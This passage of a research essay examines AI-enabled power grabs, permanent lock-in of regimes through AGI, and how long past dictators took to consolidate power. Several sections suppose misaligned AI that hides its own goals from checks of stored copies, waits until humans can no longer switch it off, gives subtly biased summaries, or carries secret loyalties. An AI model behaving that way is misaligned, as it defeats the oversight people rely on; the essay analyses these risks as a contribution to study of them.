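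Courts could become hollow in a similar way. Hadshar expects there to be so much information that people will have to let AI filter it, and she worries about how this will affect journalists and the Supreme Court. A judge might then rule in good faith while relying on a biased AI summary of the case. Qureshi doubted that people would trust what an AI said about its own makers. Hadshar agreed that blatant bias might put people off, but she is more concerned about bias mild enough that they keep using the systems.

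*Gradual Disempowerment*, the 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, gives a reason governments might stop listening to voters. A state that depends on its citizens' work has a selfish interest in keeping them productive and reasonably content. According to *Position*, the paper's 2025 ICML conference version, a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens were represented. AI would also give states more influence over culture, which could make it harder for people to organise, and all of this could happen without anyone planning it.

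Hadshar compares the problem to the "resource curse", the tendency of states that depend on oil or diamonds to treat their people badly. By her rough figures, oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Norway may have stayed democratic because it already had strong institutions before it had oil revenue, in which case other established democracies might cope with AI too. Or the reason may be that it still needs other sources of revenue, which would be more worrying because Hadshar expects all revenue to come from AI eventually. Norway differs from the other countries in both respects, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

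Qureshi objected that retired and unemployed people can vote even though they produce nothing. Hadshar accepted that values matter but didn't want to rely on them. Pensioners are also an imperfect precedent, because they have allies among workers, who can strike and expect to retire one day. Pensioners would lose those allies if nobody worked.

Offices can outlast the power that once went with them. In an online discussion that opens with *Also very rough response*, one of the paper's authors pointed to HM Revenue and Customs, which collects taxes in the name of a king who has little say in how they are used. Another commenter replied that British kings had not lost their power through subtle drift, since Charles I was executed and James II lost his throne after defying Parliament.

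The reply is historically sound, and it weakens the claim that people tend to lose power without noticing. But those kings knew what they were losing, while voters might not realize they were losing power if they still went to the polls every two years.

### Losing before anyone notices

Kokotajlo made a related argument about takeovers by AI itself in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020). He wrote that people planning their careers should care about the "point of no return", the day when those trying to reduce the danger lose most of their ability to do so. That day could come years before AI visibly rules anything.

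In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still confined to its developer's computers, but nobody knows how to make such systems safe and rivals are about to release their own. In another, fairly limited AI is making so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing it down. In the last, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made politics so tribal that governments won't take the danger seriously.

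The same reasoning applies to human rulers. Suppose plotters in one country seize power overnight, and the public knows by morning. The plotters need human workers for another two years, so the resistance window lasts two years. In a second country, a president takes ten years to gain full control. Machines make strikes and mutinies useless in the seventh year, but the public doesn't realise what is happening until the eighth, so there is no resistance window even though the takeover is much slower.

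If the second president had instead gained control in the fifth year, people would have had two years to resist, but nobody would have known it. Those two years would have been of little use to anyone hoping to organise a general strike against a dictator.

Even when the window is zero, people may have had a chance to resist earlier. In the second country, they had seven years in which they could have stopped the president, even without recognising a takeover. In the 80,000 Hours scenario, a court that blocked the merger on ordinary competition grounds might have done more for democracy than a large protest three years later. Kokotajlo also allowed that influence might fade over several years, in which case people who acted late would still have a chance, though a poor one.

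A slow takeover is more dangerous if automation is fast. A president who started today and needed eight years would finish around the time Cotra thinks AI could probably survive without humans. If Lee's median of 50 years is closer to the truth, the same president would still depend on electricians and lorry drivers, and the delay would have weakened the public's ability to resist much less.

Constitutional delays would also protect people less if everything else sped up. In *Tom Davidson*, a 2026 interview with Selcuk Gultasli for the European Center for Populism Studies, Davidson said that something like the tenfold acceleration MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine might eventually happen. A senator's six-year term would then contain about as much change as sixty years do now. Elections would still be held on the same schedule, so a president might have a loyal robot army before the second one.

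### Many chances to object

Wiblin suggested to Davidson that a coup may be over in a day, whereas a president who changes the system step by step has to keep winning. He added that much of the process might be obvious, and that opponents could concentrate on denying the president a supermajority in the Senate or among the states.

Davidson answered that people object in other countries too, but the leader usually has massive popular support and outmanoeuvres them. Each step can also have an innocent explanation. A government might restrict part of the press by claiming that it disrupts public order when the country should be focusing on a foreign enemy. Davidson thinks very capable AI could be good at predicting the public's reaction and finding the steps that are easiest to defend.

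Repeated chances to object help most when they are independent. If a takeover requires ten steps and opponents have an independent one-in-five chance of stopping each, they have an 89% chance of stopping at least one. But if the same court rules on every step and the president has already filled it with loyalists, opponents who lose the first case will probably lose the other nine. A president who loses a case can often try again with a slightly different order.

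Davidson is more optimistic about gradual changes that nobody is steering. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his reply to Kulveit and colleagues, he asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerged. He guesses that disempowerment of this kind is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. In the discussion that followed, he asked why the people in charge wouldn't see that they were losing control and adjust the AI's goals. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that they might see it and accept it anyway, because they would be rich and powerful for the next hundred years.

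Davidson's question is less reassuring when somebody is deliberately trying to stop people from noticing. Hadshar told Qureshi that she worries more about scenarios with powerful schemers than about those driven by impersonal forces, and that she thinks we will probably end up in one with schemers.

How much people notice will depend partly on what is changing. Davidson pointed out to Gultasli that Americans are already resisting new data centres, which they can see, while a company could improve its algorithms enormously without outsiders understanding what was happening. Secret loyalties and biased advice would also be hard to spot. But to finally end workers' leverage, a ruler would have to replace the country's electricians, miners and lorry drivers, which can't be done secretly because it would take millions of robots and the factories to build them.

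This makes it less likely than the scenarios suggest that people would have no time to resist, though it's still possible. People could watch robots take their jobs without seeing what it meant for their political power. Hadshar imagines voters who worry about lost incomes and press for better handouts but never ask for stronger checks on the government. A looming war or an argument about rights for AI could also distract them, and wealthy people who might have led the opposition could be getting richer. But she thinks people would "fight tooth and nail" if the danger were easy to see and nothing else seemed more urgent.

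Hadshar also sees some hope in the years before full automation. If manual workers became more valuable for a while, as Binder expects too, they could use that leverage to demand stronger institutions before they lost it. But during that time their wages would be rising and elections would still appear to work, so many of them would see little reason to make those demands.

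## Could anything reopen the window once domestic resistance has failed?

Rulers who no longer fear strikes, mutinies or elections can still die, be betrayed by allies or be defeated by foreign armies. A ruler's death has ended regimes that citizens couldn't, often because the successor wanted a different system. Francisco Franco chose Juan Carlos to carry on his system in Spain, but within a few years of Franco's death the new king had helped to replace it with a democracy. A takeover becomes permanent only if the rulers can deal with all three dangers.

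Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that advanced AI could remove most of them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. William MacAskill summarises and extends their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

### How a regime could stay the same

Suppose one power dominates the world and wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely. In MacAskill's summary, it first trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It then puts the AGI in charge of the country, or builds all its military and police robots to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building robots that don't. It stores copies of the AGI in several places. It also reloads the original from time to time to check the newer versions, because an AI that keeps learning may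 gradually change.

An AGI doesn't age, so nobody has to inherit its position. The regime can test whether each new version of its AI agrees with the first, while a king can only hope that his son will share his views. AI guards have no ambitions of their own, so they have no reason to betray the regime. Keeping copies of the AGI protects it against accidents. If each of ten copies had an independent 1% chance of being lost in a given year, the chance of losing all ten that year would be one in 10<sup>20</sup>. Copies give much less protection in a war, because an enemy would try to destroy all ten at once.

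Human rulers might also avoid death. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Medicine might eventually let biological rulers live indefinitely. A regime could also design new generations to approve of it, and would then need little surveillance because nobody would want to rebel.

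All this relies on the strong assumptions that the AI is aligned, that the regime can stop rival machines from appearing, and that no stronger power exists outside it. MacAskill thinks a single country could use the same method at home, but the result would last indefinitely only if that country came to dominate the world or could keep a stable share of global power.

The method also suits a constitution better than a dictator. If the machines obey one man, someone else must take control of them when he dies, and his family and generals can fight over who. He could avoid the fight by handing enforcement to an AGI, but then he couldn't change the rules himself, which many dictators would hate. And an AGI restored from an old copy would have no information about what had happened since, so it would have trouble applying the rules to new situations.

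### Ten years, then twenty, then forty

Rulers wouldn't need all this technology on the day they took power. MacAskill describes a world government that can make itself very likely to survive for ten years. It uses those ten years to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He uses the numbers as an illustration and doesn't estimate how long each stage would take.

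Whether a government can last forever depends on how quickly its risk of falling declines. If its first stage lasts 10 years, each later stage lasts twice as long as the one before, and it has a 90% chance of surviving each stage, then it has only a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, or 10,230 years, and it will almost certainly fall eventually. If it instead halves its chance of failure at every stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, it has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. Surviving for longer each time therefore doesn't show that rulers are reducing the risk quickly enough to stay in power indefinitely.

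MacAskill argues that history could settle into a lasting state even though it has been in constant flux so far, just as a roulette ball settles after an unpredictable spin. This depends on whether the causes of change will weaken. He points out that past rulers died, couldn't choose their successors' values and faced inventions they hadn't foreseen. The first two limits might disappear fairly soon. The third would disappear only when there was little left to invent, and before then AI could produce new inventions faster than ever. MacAskill expects this upheaval to give rulers a strong motive to secure their position, but it could also bring them down, so they would probably be most vulnerable in the first few decades.

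MacAskill is also more interested in whether values last than in whether a particular ruler does. One of his examples is the American Founding Fathers, whose liberal values have survived in modified form for more than 250 years. He suggests that those values could last far longer if the United States built them into AGI-run institutions. That wouldn't require anyone to stay in power.

He guesses that about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be will disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or a takeover by AI. That figure isn't the probability of a permanent dictatorship. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go*, a forum post introducing the essay, he says he is "not very confident" that the events he describes will happen at all.

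### Could other countries step in?

Davidson and colleagues accept that if coup leaders controlled only one state, other countries could stop them from making their rule permanent, but they don't discuss how. Invasion would be extremely dangerous if the state had nuclear weapons, as the United States and China do.

An embargo looks more promising. No country can make everything it needs. Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) supposes for illustration that a sudden end to trade would temporarily cut output to a third of its previous level. Rulers who couldn't import parts for their robots might need human workers again, who could strike. An embargo could therefore reopen the resistance window, whereas an invasion would remove the rulers without giving citizens any new power over them.

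Countries that lead in AI could also refuse to sell it to governments likely to misuse it, or sell only systems with safeguards. When the host of the AXRP podcast suggested this as a way to prevent coups abroad, Davidson worried that it would only delay them, because China would eventually develop its own powerful AI and sell it to autocracies. He also wasn't enthusiastic about countries intervening in one another's affairs, and said the prospects for avoiding an executive coup in places like China and Russia sometimes felt "a bit hopeless".

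The non-interference treaties mentioned earlier could take away even these options. MacAskill explains how AI could enforce one. Two countries would build all their military and police AI to obey the treaty, and each would check the other's systems. This scheme depends on reading an AI's goals from its internal workings, which researchers can't yet do reliably. Countries might sign only to avoid a war, but a democracy that signed would also give up the chance to help the other country's citizens later, unless the treaty had an end date.

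Rulers might not need a treaty if defence became much easier than attack. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways around them. MacAskill thinks very advanced technology might make such an advantage last. In that case, several dictatorships could each survive without dominating the world.

### From one country to the world

A ruler who did dominate other countries would have nothing to fear from them. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that the best way to take over the world might be to seize the United States first, then use its economy, army and lead in AI against everyone else. Shulman's comparison with Britain's rise, described earlier, suggests that the lead in AI could eventually give the country most of the world's output. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also compares AI to the Industrial Revolution and asks whether it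 could bring a second "Great Divergence" between leading countries and the rest.

Davidson's post examines how such a lead might grow. Today, large and small economies grow at similar rates, so a country that is eight times as large as another stays eight times as large. Once machines can do all the work, a larger output can pay for more machine workers, and growth may speed up as the economy expands. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

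Y(t) = Y<sub>0</sub> / (1 − kY<sub>0</sub>t),

where Y<sub>0</sub> is output at the start, t is time and k sets the pace. The growth rate is proportional to output, so the larger economy pulls away.

Suppose two blocs that don't trade with each other start with 60% and 40% of world output, a ratio of 1.5. Under the formula, the larger bloc's output becomes infinite at a finite date. The ratio rises to 2 halfway to that date, 6 at 90% of the way, and 51 at 99%. Real output can't become infinite, so the formula must fail at some point, but by then the larger bloc might be producing nearly everything.

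The same formula shows why leading in AI wouldn't be enough. If the United States still had 25% of world output and everyone else traded freely, the other 75% would act like one larger economy and outgrow it. To prevent that, the leader would need more than half of world output. The United States and its allies together already have that much, but the allies might not want to help a government that had just abolished American democracy.

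Davidson's greatest doubt about whether one country could dominate the world is that other countries could copy its technology. If American AI teaches German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, people in Germany can study the robots and learn to copy them. A government that wanted to dominate the world would have to forbid many such deals, even though they would make its own companies richer. Davidson thinks the United States isn't currently coordinated enough to do this. A small group that had staged a coup might manage it, because obedient AI could run the government and much of the economy for it. A coup might therefore remove one of the main obstacles to global dominance.

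Even an enormous technological lead could be temporary, since other countries would catch up once the leader ran out of things to invent. Davidson suggests that the leader could stay ahead by taking resources in space, which are far greater than those on Earth. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output that claimed 90% of the solar system's resources would keep its advantage after its technological lead had gone. MacAskill notes in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* that it might not have to fight anyone to claim them.

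### How long would dominance take?

Davidson gives no estimate of the time between a coup and global dominance. He writes that the growth argument requires output to double every couple of years, and that output might eventually double in weeks.

In Davidson's most detailed calculation, a company starts with $1 trillion of machines and factories, while the rest of the world has $400 trillion. If the company's total doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson would bet against such speed immediately after AGI, when he expects a doubling to take about a year. He later added that monthly doubling seemed more plausible if AI had already greatly improved its own software. With yearly doublings, the same growth would take nine years, which would give other countries much longer to respond.

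In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter thought that even a small nation could do so if its head start in AI was long enough ("Years definitely, months maybe"). The commenter assumed that nobody would attack the country or impose a very strong blockade, but those are the obvious things to try against a new dictatorship.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, is not about coups, but it does estimate how long one bloc might take to pull far ahead of another. It simulates 20 years of competition between two blocs, one of which starts with an AI lead of three months to two years. The 4,000 simulations varied how fast technology spreads, how much income goes into new hardware and whether better AI speeds up AI research. In about a fifth of them, the economies tended back towards parity.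 In about half, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower. Nearly all of those runs involved AI accelerating its own improvement, and they took about ten years on average to reach that gap.

Sytsma also tested what happened if the follower waited until the leader was five times as rich before trying to hold it back. The strongest policy restricted the leader's access to computing power and slowed its investment in hardware. It prevented the 100-fold gap in only 12% of the runs with self-accelerating AI, but in 93% of the others. Countries that hoped to contain a new dictatorship might therefore have to act while its lead still looked small, and perhaps before they agreed whether a coup had taken place.

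The shares aren't probabilities, because Sytsma drew the assumptions at random from wide and sometimes speculative ranges. The model also leaves out alliances, and Sytsma doesn't claim that a rich leader could coerce the follower or stay ahead forever. Even so, ten years is much longer than the days or months that domestic resistance might last against rulers who had already automated the army and the economy. Other countries could keep some ability to intervene for years after citizens had lost the ability to resist.

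### Losing power to the machines

A ruler could defeat every human opponent and still lose to his own robot army, like the president in Davidson's scenario whose robots only seemed loyal. Davidson told AXRP that such a president would be "laying the groundwork for AI takeover". He doesn't say how long the takeover would take, and a misaligned system might wait until humans could no longer switch it off.

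Comparing a new version of the AI with the original would show whether its goals had changed, but this wouldn't protect the ruler if the original was hiding a goal of its own. Every faithful copy would hide the same goal, and the regime would be relying on an AI with that goal to do the checking.

Daniel Filan of AXRP hoped that the risk of misalignment would deter people from trying to seize power. He argued that the head of an AI company who was 95% sure his system was aligned would still be taking a one-in-20 risk of handing the world to a machine, and presumably already has a comfortable life. Davidson wasn't convinced, because companies may accept similar risks whenever they release a new model. But he agreed that plotters might have to deploy their AI in the army unusually fast, and that worries about misalignment could make them hesitate.

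Davidson also expects that people will be able to build secretly loyal AI before AI can hide its own goals equally well. A huge team of AI researchers could train a system to pass particular tests, whereas a misaligned system would have to work out how to pass them alone. The first plotters might therefore have good reason to trust their AI. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that he thinks the most likely outcome is that AI proves fairly easy to align. If he is right, most such rulers wouldn't lose power to misaligned AI.

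The machines could also be secretly loyal to another person, such as an engineer who helped to build them. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that somebody could invent a better test five years later and discover such a loyalty in a stored copy of an old model. He was describing a risk for plotters inside companies, but a ruler who ran the test on his own army might also find that it was loyal to someone else.

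### Who would end up with the power?

Citizens would gain little if misaligned machines or a disloyal engineer overthrew the ruler, since the new rulers would need them no more than the old one did. Conquest by another dictatorship would be no better. Citizens would have more hope if a democracy forced the regime to restore elections, or if an embargo made the regime depend on their work again.

The ruler might also give up power voluntarily. MacAskill accepts that even a dictator of the whole world could do this, or could develop better values after long reflection. He doesn't think this is likely, because dictators needn't listen to anyone who disagrees with them, and people who seize that much power are more likely than most to be narcissistic or sadistic. A ruler who lived for centuries would at least have many chances to reconsider.

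Foreign help would remain possible only until the regime dominated other countries, bound them by treaty or became too well defended to threaten. After that, the window could reopen only if the regime's AI systems failed or the ruler changed his mind. His change of mind would not help if he had already ordered the systems to ignore it.

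## How long did past rulers take to consolidate power?

Past rulers had no obedient machines, so they could become secure only by winning over, frightening or replacing people. Hitler arguably did this in eighteen months, while Myanmar's generals, who seized power in 2021, still hadn't done it by late 2026. Estimates of how long consolidation took depend on what counts as its end. Scholars have studied when rulers gain and lose power much more closely than when they become secure.

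### Safe from whom?

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) presents a widely used list of coups. Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier datasets, checked the events against news reports, and kept 457 illegal attempts by people inside the state to unseat its leader. They count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, as 227 did. Their updated data uses the same rule.

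A ruler who passes this test may be far from secure. Myanmar's generals had passed it by 8 February 2021, before most of the war that followed their coup. The test also counts the 2005 coup in Mauritania as a success, although its leaders organised elections and barred soldiers from standing instead of trying to consolidate power. Powell and Thyne call the threshold "somewhat arbitrary". They also left out 52 executive coups, in which leaders seized extra powers for themselves, so their list provides no evidence about such coups.

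In *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, the political scientist Milan Svolik models when a dictator becomes safe from the people who put him in power. The dictator shares power with allies who can threaten a coup if he takes more than his share. Because a coup is risky, they may let a small power grab pass, which leaves them a little weaker when the next one comes. Svolik calls the dictatorship contested while the allies can still credibly threaten to remove the dictator, and established once he has taken so much power that they no longer can.

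The model doesn't specify how many years consolidation takes, and most dictators never achieve it. In Svolik's data, the median dictator lasts 3.5 years, and only about one in ten lasts 20 years or more. Even excluding those who fell within a year, the median is only six years. Svolik also found that insiders removed about two thirds of the dictators who lost power unconstitutionally after the Second World War, which explains why this research focuses more on dictators' allies than on the public.

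In *Power Concentration*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) study the same struggle between dictators and their inner circles. For each year of each dictatorship, they recorded eight signs of personal power. Four concern civilian posts and the ruling party, such as whether jobs depend on loyalty to the dictator. The other four concern force, such as whether he personally controls the security services, has his own paramilitary unit, or imprisons and kills officers without a fair trial.

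In *Personalism in Dictatorships*, Escribà-Folch and Timoneda used these records to determine what 466 dictators did first and how long they waited before their next move. The most common first move against the armed forces was to promote loyal officers. Of the 139 dictators who began with that alone, 84% did it in their first year. Fifty dictators purged officers as part of their first move, and another 29 made a purge their second move, on average about six years after the first. Dictators who founded a party after filling civilian posts with loyalists also took about six years to do it. On average, dictators' personal power grew quickly in their first years and more slowly after about twenty.

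Individual rulers differed widely from these averages. Kim Il Sung carried out a large purge two years after taking over North Korea in 1948. Mao Zedong appointed loyal officers soon after his victory in 1949 but, by this measure, didn't take personal control of China's army until 1964.

These are probably the best available figures on how long it takes a dictator to escape his allies' control, but the records have only one entry per year, so a step in "the first year" could have come in the first week or the eleventh month. The figures also leave out public resistance. A dictator could control every senior officer and still lose to a general strike, so we need individual cases to see when wider resistance stopped being effective.

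### Germany and Russia

Adolf Hitler lawfully became chancellor on 30 January 1933, in a cabinet with only two other Nazis. President Hindenburg, who had the army's loyalty, could still dismiss him. In February, after a fire at the parliament building, an emergency decree suspended civil liberties. In March, parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws without parliament. The Nazis took over the trade unions in May, and by mid-July theirs was the only legal party. A year later, Hitler had the leaders of the party's paramilitary force murdered, which pleased the army. When Hindenburg died on 2 August 1934, Hitler took over his powers, and soldiers swore an oath to Hitler personally.

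Hitler took eighteen months to consolidate power if effective opposition ended with Hindenburg's death. That endpoint is reasonable because nobody was then left who could lawfully dismiss him. But *The Coming of the Third Reich*, the first volume of Richard Evans's history of Nazi Germany, ends in the summer of 1933, when the other parties and the unions had already gone. Using that date would give about six months. Peter Hoffmann's history of the German resistance supports a much later date, since it describes officers planning a coup in September 1938 and the attempt to kill Hitler in July 1944. If a plot by officers counts as effective opposition, such opposition remained possible for more than eleven years.

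The Bolsheviks took much longer after seizing Petrograd, then Russia's capital, on 7 November 1917. Civil servants and bank employees went on strike against them, and the new government had to send armed men to the State Bank to get money. A rival party won the most seats in an elected assembly, which the government shut down after one day in January 1918. The Bolsheviks then fought a civil war against several armies, foreign troops and peasant rebels. They had too few experienced commanders, so they took on tens of thousands of the tsar's former officers and threatened to arrest the families of any who deserted.

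Historians often date the end of the Russian Civil War to October 1922, when the Red Army reached Vladivostok, almost five years after the Bolsheviks seized power. Others prefer November 1920, when the last big anti-Bolshevik army in European Russia sailed away from Crimea, but that seems too early because sailors at the Kronstadt naval base, once among the Bolsheviks' keenest supporters, rebelled in March 1921. Jonathan Smele argues for a later end in *The "Russian" Civil Wars, 1916–1926*, partly because of fighting in Central Asia.

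The Nazis consolidated power faster than the Bolsheviks partly because they had less to replace. Most German judges, police officers and tax collectors stayed in their jobs, and the army chose to cooperate. The Bolsheviks had to build an army while fighting opponents who already had armies and held large parts of the country. The German case shows that a ruler can become secure quickly without replacing the state's employees, if enough of them are willing to serve him.

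### Venezuela and Myanmar

Hugo Chávez became president of Venezuela in February 1999 after winning a fair election. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *How Dictatorships Work*, place the country's authoritarian turn between 2002 and 2005, when his government harassed and arrested opponents and interfered with the media. The strongest attempts to remove him came in the same years. Officers deposed Chávez in April 2002, but he returned to power within two days. In December, managers and workers at the state oil company joined a general strike, which cut output of oil, Venezuela's main export, by more than two thirds. The strike collapsed after about two months, and the government fired some 18,000 oil workers.

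Losing these fights weakened the opposition, because Chávez could then replace disloyal officers and oil managers. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda describe a similar pattern elsewhere. After a failed coup, the ruler knows he has enemies inside the regime, and another attempt is less threatening for a while, so he has a reason and an opportunity to take more power. A badly timed attempt to reverse a takeover could therefore shorten the time in which resistance remains possible.

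The opposition still won two thirds of the seats in the legislature in December 2015, two and a half years after Chávez's death. His successor, Nicolás Maduro, got around this majority with the help of loyal judges. In August 2017 a new assembly, which the opposition had boycotted, took over lawmaking. Effective opposition plausibly ended then, eighteen and a half years after Chávez took office and about twelve years after the latest date that Geddes and colleagues give for the authoritarian turn.

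Venezuela's opposition would dispute that date. It ran again in the July 2024 presidential election and published tally sheets from most polling stations, which showed that its candidate had won easily. Maduro stayed in office anyway. American forces captured him in January 2026, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over. Members of his government remained in power, so Geddes and colleagues would normally treat this as a change of leader within the same regime.

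Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021, hours before a newly elected parliament was due to meet. Doctors, teachers, railway workers and bank staff stopped work in a large civil disobedience movement. Soldiers fired on protesters, many of whom then took up arms, often with help from ethnic armies that had been fighting the state for decades. In late 2023 an alliance of these armies began an offensive that drove government troops out of much of the north. The generals responded by drafting civilians, and later recovered some of the lost towns.

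Myanmar's army held elections in December 2025 and January 2026 without the party that had won the previous ones, and a party allied with the army won. The generals can present this as a return to normal government, but the rival National Unity Government, which ousted members of parliament helped to set up, rejects it. In late 2026, almost six years after the coup, the army held the capital and the biggest cities but not the whole country, so no event yet marks the end of effective opposition. The strikes made the country much harder to govern, but they didn't bring down a government whose soldiers were willing to shoot.

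| Country | Control of the state | Event taken as the end of effective opposition | Time between them | Other possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | January 1933 | Hindenburg's death and the army's oath, August 1934 | 18 months | About 6 months; over 11 years |
| Russia | November 1917 | Red Army reaches Vladivostok, October 1922 | Almost 5 years | 3 years; about 9 years |
| Venezuela | By 2005, after 6 years of gradual change | New assembly takes over law-making, August 2017 | About 12 years | Still open in 2024, according to the opposition |
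| Myanmar | February 2021 | None by late 2026 | Almost 6 years so far | About 5 years, if the army's election counts |

These cases illustrate the range and aren't a representative sample, so averaging them would be meaningless. The time to consolidate power depends as much on the end date chosen as on the country. For Germany, the longest estimate is about twenty times the shortest.

### Takeovers that failed or came undone

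Some takeovers fail before the ruler can start to consolidate power. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Staff blocked the doors with furniture while members climbed over the fence. All 190 members who reached the chamber voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. Commanders later testified that they had received orders to drag the members out and had not done so. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April.

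The Soviet plotters of August 1991 included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service. They held President Gorbachev at his holiday home for three days. Powell and Thyne count the attempt as a failure because the plotters didn't hold power for a week.

Neither case shows how long a resistance window lasts, because Yoon never gained control of the state and the Soviet plotters barely did. Even when a group has clearly taken power, the time it takes people to remove it is only a minimum length for the window. If a strike topples a government after three months, resistance was possible for at least that long, but it might have remained possible for decades.

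Davidson described a more informative case to AXRP, in which Ghanaian officers eventually gave up power in the face of widespread discontent. Davidson gives no names or dates, but the closest match is probably the military government that took over in January 1972. Students and professionals went on strike against it in 1977, and other officers replaced its leader the next year. In June 1979 junior soldiers helped Jerry Rawlings seize power, and that September he handed over to an elected president, after more than seven and a half years of army rule. If Davidson meant this case, discontent was only part of the reason the army gave up power, because two more coups came between the strikes and the handover.

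Ghana's elected government lasted little more than two years before Rawlings seized power again at the end of 1981. He won a multiparty election in 1992, and many scholars date the country's return to democracy from then. Geddes and colleagues date it from 2000, when his party lost an election and let the winner take office. They use this stricter rule because a dictatorship can rig an election in ways that observers don't see, whereas a defeat shows that it didn't control the result. Rawlings's regime lasted eleven years by the first date and nineteen by the second.

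### How long do resistance campaigns last?

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. About half of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the violent ones. The nonviolent campaigns lasted about three years on average, and the violent ones about nine.

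Chenoweth and Stephan start counting when a campaign begins, which may be long after the seizure of power. Ferdinand Marcos declared martial law in the Philippines in 1972, but the campaign that removed him in 1986 grew mainly out of the murder of an opposition leader in 1983. The campaign took less than three years, but resistance must have remained possible for more than thirteen. People may have spent the early years building the organisations that later led the protests.

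The three-year average also covers campaigns of very different lengths. Egyptians forced out Hosni Mubarak after 18 days of mass protest in 2011, while the Polish trade union Solidarity took nine years to succeed, from 1980 to 1989. Still, if rulers could have made resistance impossible within a year of each campaign's start, many of the successful campaigns would have failed.

More recent campaigns have succeeded less often. Chenoweth found that only about a third of the nonviolent campaigns of the 2010s succeeded, although violent ones did even worse. One likely reason is that governments have learned how to respond. Recent movements may also have struggled because they tended to be smaller and to rely more on street demonstrations than on strikes. Relying on demonstrations would be less effective if strikes do more to exploit a ruler's dependence on people.

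### How often do countries turn back?

V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg, scores how democratic each country is every year. It counts 99 episodes of "autocratisation", or substantial decline in democracy, that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023. In about 80% of them, the country became an autocracy. But 46% of the 99 episodes ended in what V-Dem calls a U-turn, in which the country became democratic again soon afterwards, usually at about its old level.

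In these U-turns, the decline stopped on average within four years of starting and reversed within six, or roughly one electoral cycle. V-Dem finds that no democracy, with the possible exception of Bolivia, has regained its former level after declining for more than ten years, and concludes that reversal after a decade is "close to impossible".

These figures count from the first signs of decline. The resistance window starts later, when the last effective check fails, so a reversal after six years could mean that the rulers had full control for only one or two. The average also covers only the countries that reversed their decline. Those still declining in 2023 might add some much longer times if they recover.

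Other U-turn figures look more encouraging but include countries that weren't democracies to begin with. *When autocratization is reversed*, the 2025 article behind much of V-Dem's brief, reports that 52% of all episodes become U-turns, rising to 73% over the last 30 years. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) point out in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* that 36 of the 68 U-turns between 1900 and 2022 started and ended in autocracy. A dictatorship that becomes harsher and then relaxes may have had the same people in charge throughout.

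Bianchi and colleagues also checked whether the recoveries lasted. Before 1994, about 82% of the countries that returned to democracy stayed at the restored level for at least five years. Since then, nearly 90% have not. The only exceptions were Mali and Malawi, and both stopped being democratic in the sixth year.

They blame this partly on the appointees and powers that old rulers leave behind. In Sri Lanka, Mahinda Rajapaksa lost the presidency in 2015 after ten years, but his appointees remained in many of the institutions that the new government wanted to reform. In 2018 his successor tried to make him prime minister, and in 2019 his brother won the presidency. New leaders may also come to like the powers they inherit. In 2021, President Hichilema of Zambia promised to restore democracy, but his government has since stopped opposition parties from organising.

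This is bad news for democracy, but it matters less for whether people can unseat a ruler. Zambians did remove their previous president, whatever they think of the new one. In Sri Lanka, though, the family that voters had removed was back in power within five years. A count of successful reversals should ideally separate these cases, but neither V-Dem's figures nor the five-year test does.

Hungary may become the first clear exception to V-Dem's ten-year pattern. Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won two thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010. It passed a new constitution, redrew the electoral districts and put allies in charge of the courts and public media. V-Dem later classified the country as an electoral autocracy, meaning that it holds multiparty elections that aren't free and fair enough to be democratic. In April 2026, after Orbán had been in power for 16 years, Péter Magyar's Tisza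 party won more than two thirds of the seats, and Orbán conceded.

Hungary could be seen as a case where resistance remained possible for years after democracy broke down, or as one where Orbán never completed an executive coup, since an election could still remove him. Before April 2026 nobody could be sure which description was right, because the only way to find out was to defeat him in an election and see whether he left office.

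It is too early to say whether Hungary will regain its old level of democracy, and it can't pass the five-year test before 2031. It has one advantage over Poland, where the Law and Justice party lost its majority in 2023. Magyar's majority is large enough to change the constitution, while the new Polish government has had to work with a hostile Constitutional Tribunal and a president who could veto its reforms. However, Orbán also had a majority large enough to change the constitution, and he used it to weaken Hungarian democracy.

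### Did they become secure, or were they just the ones who survived?

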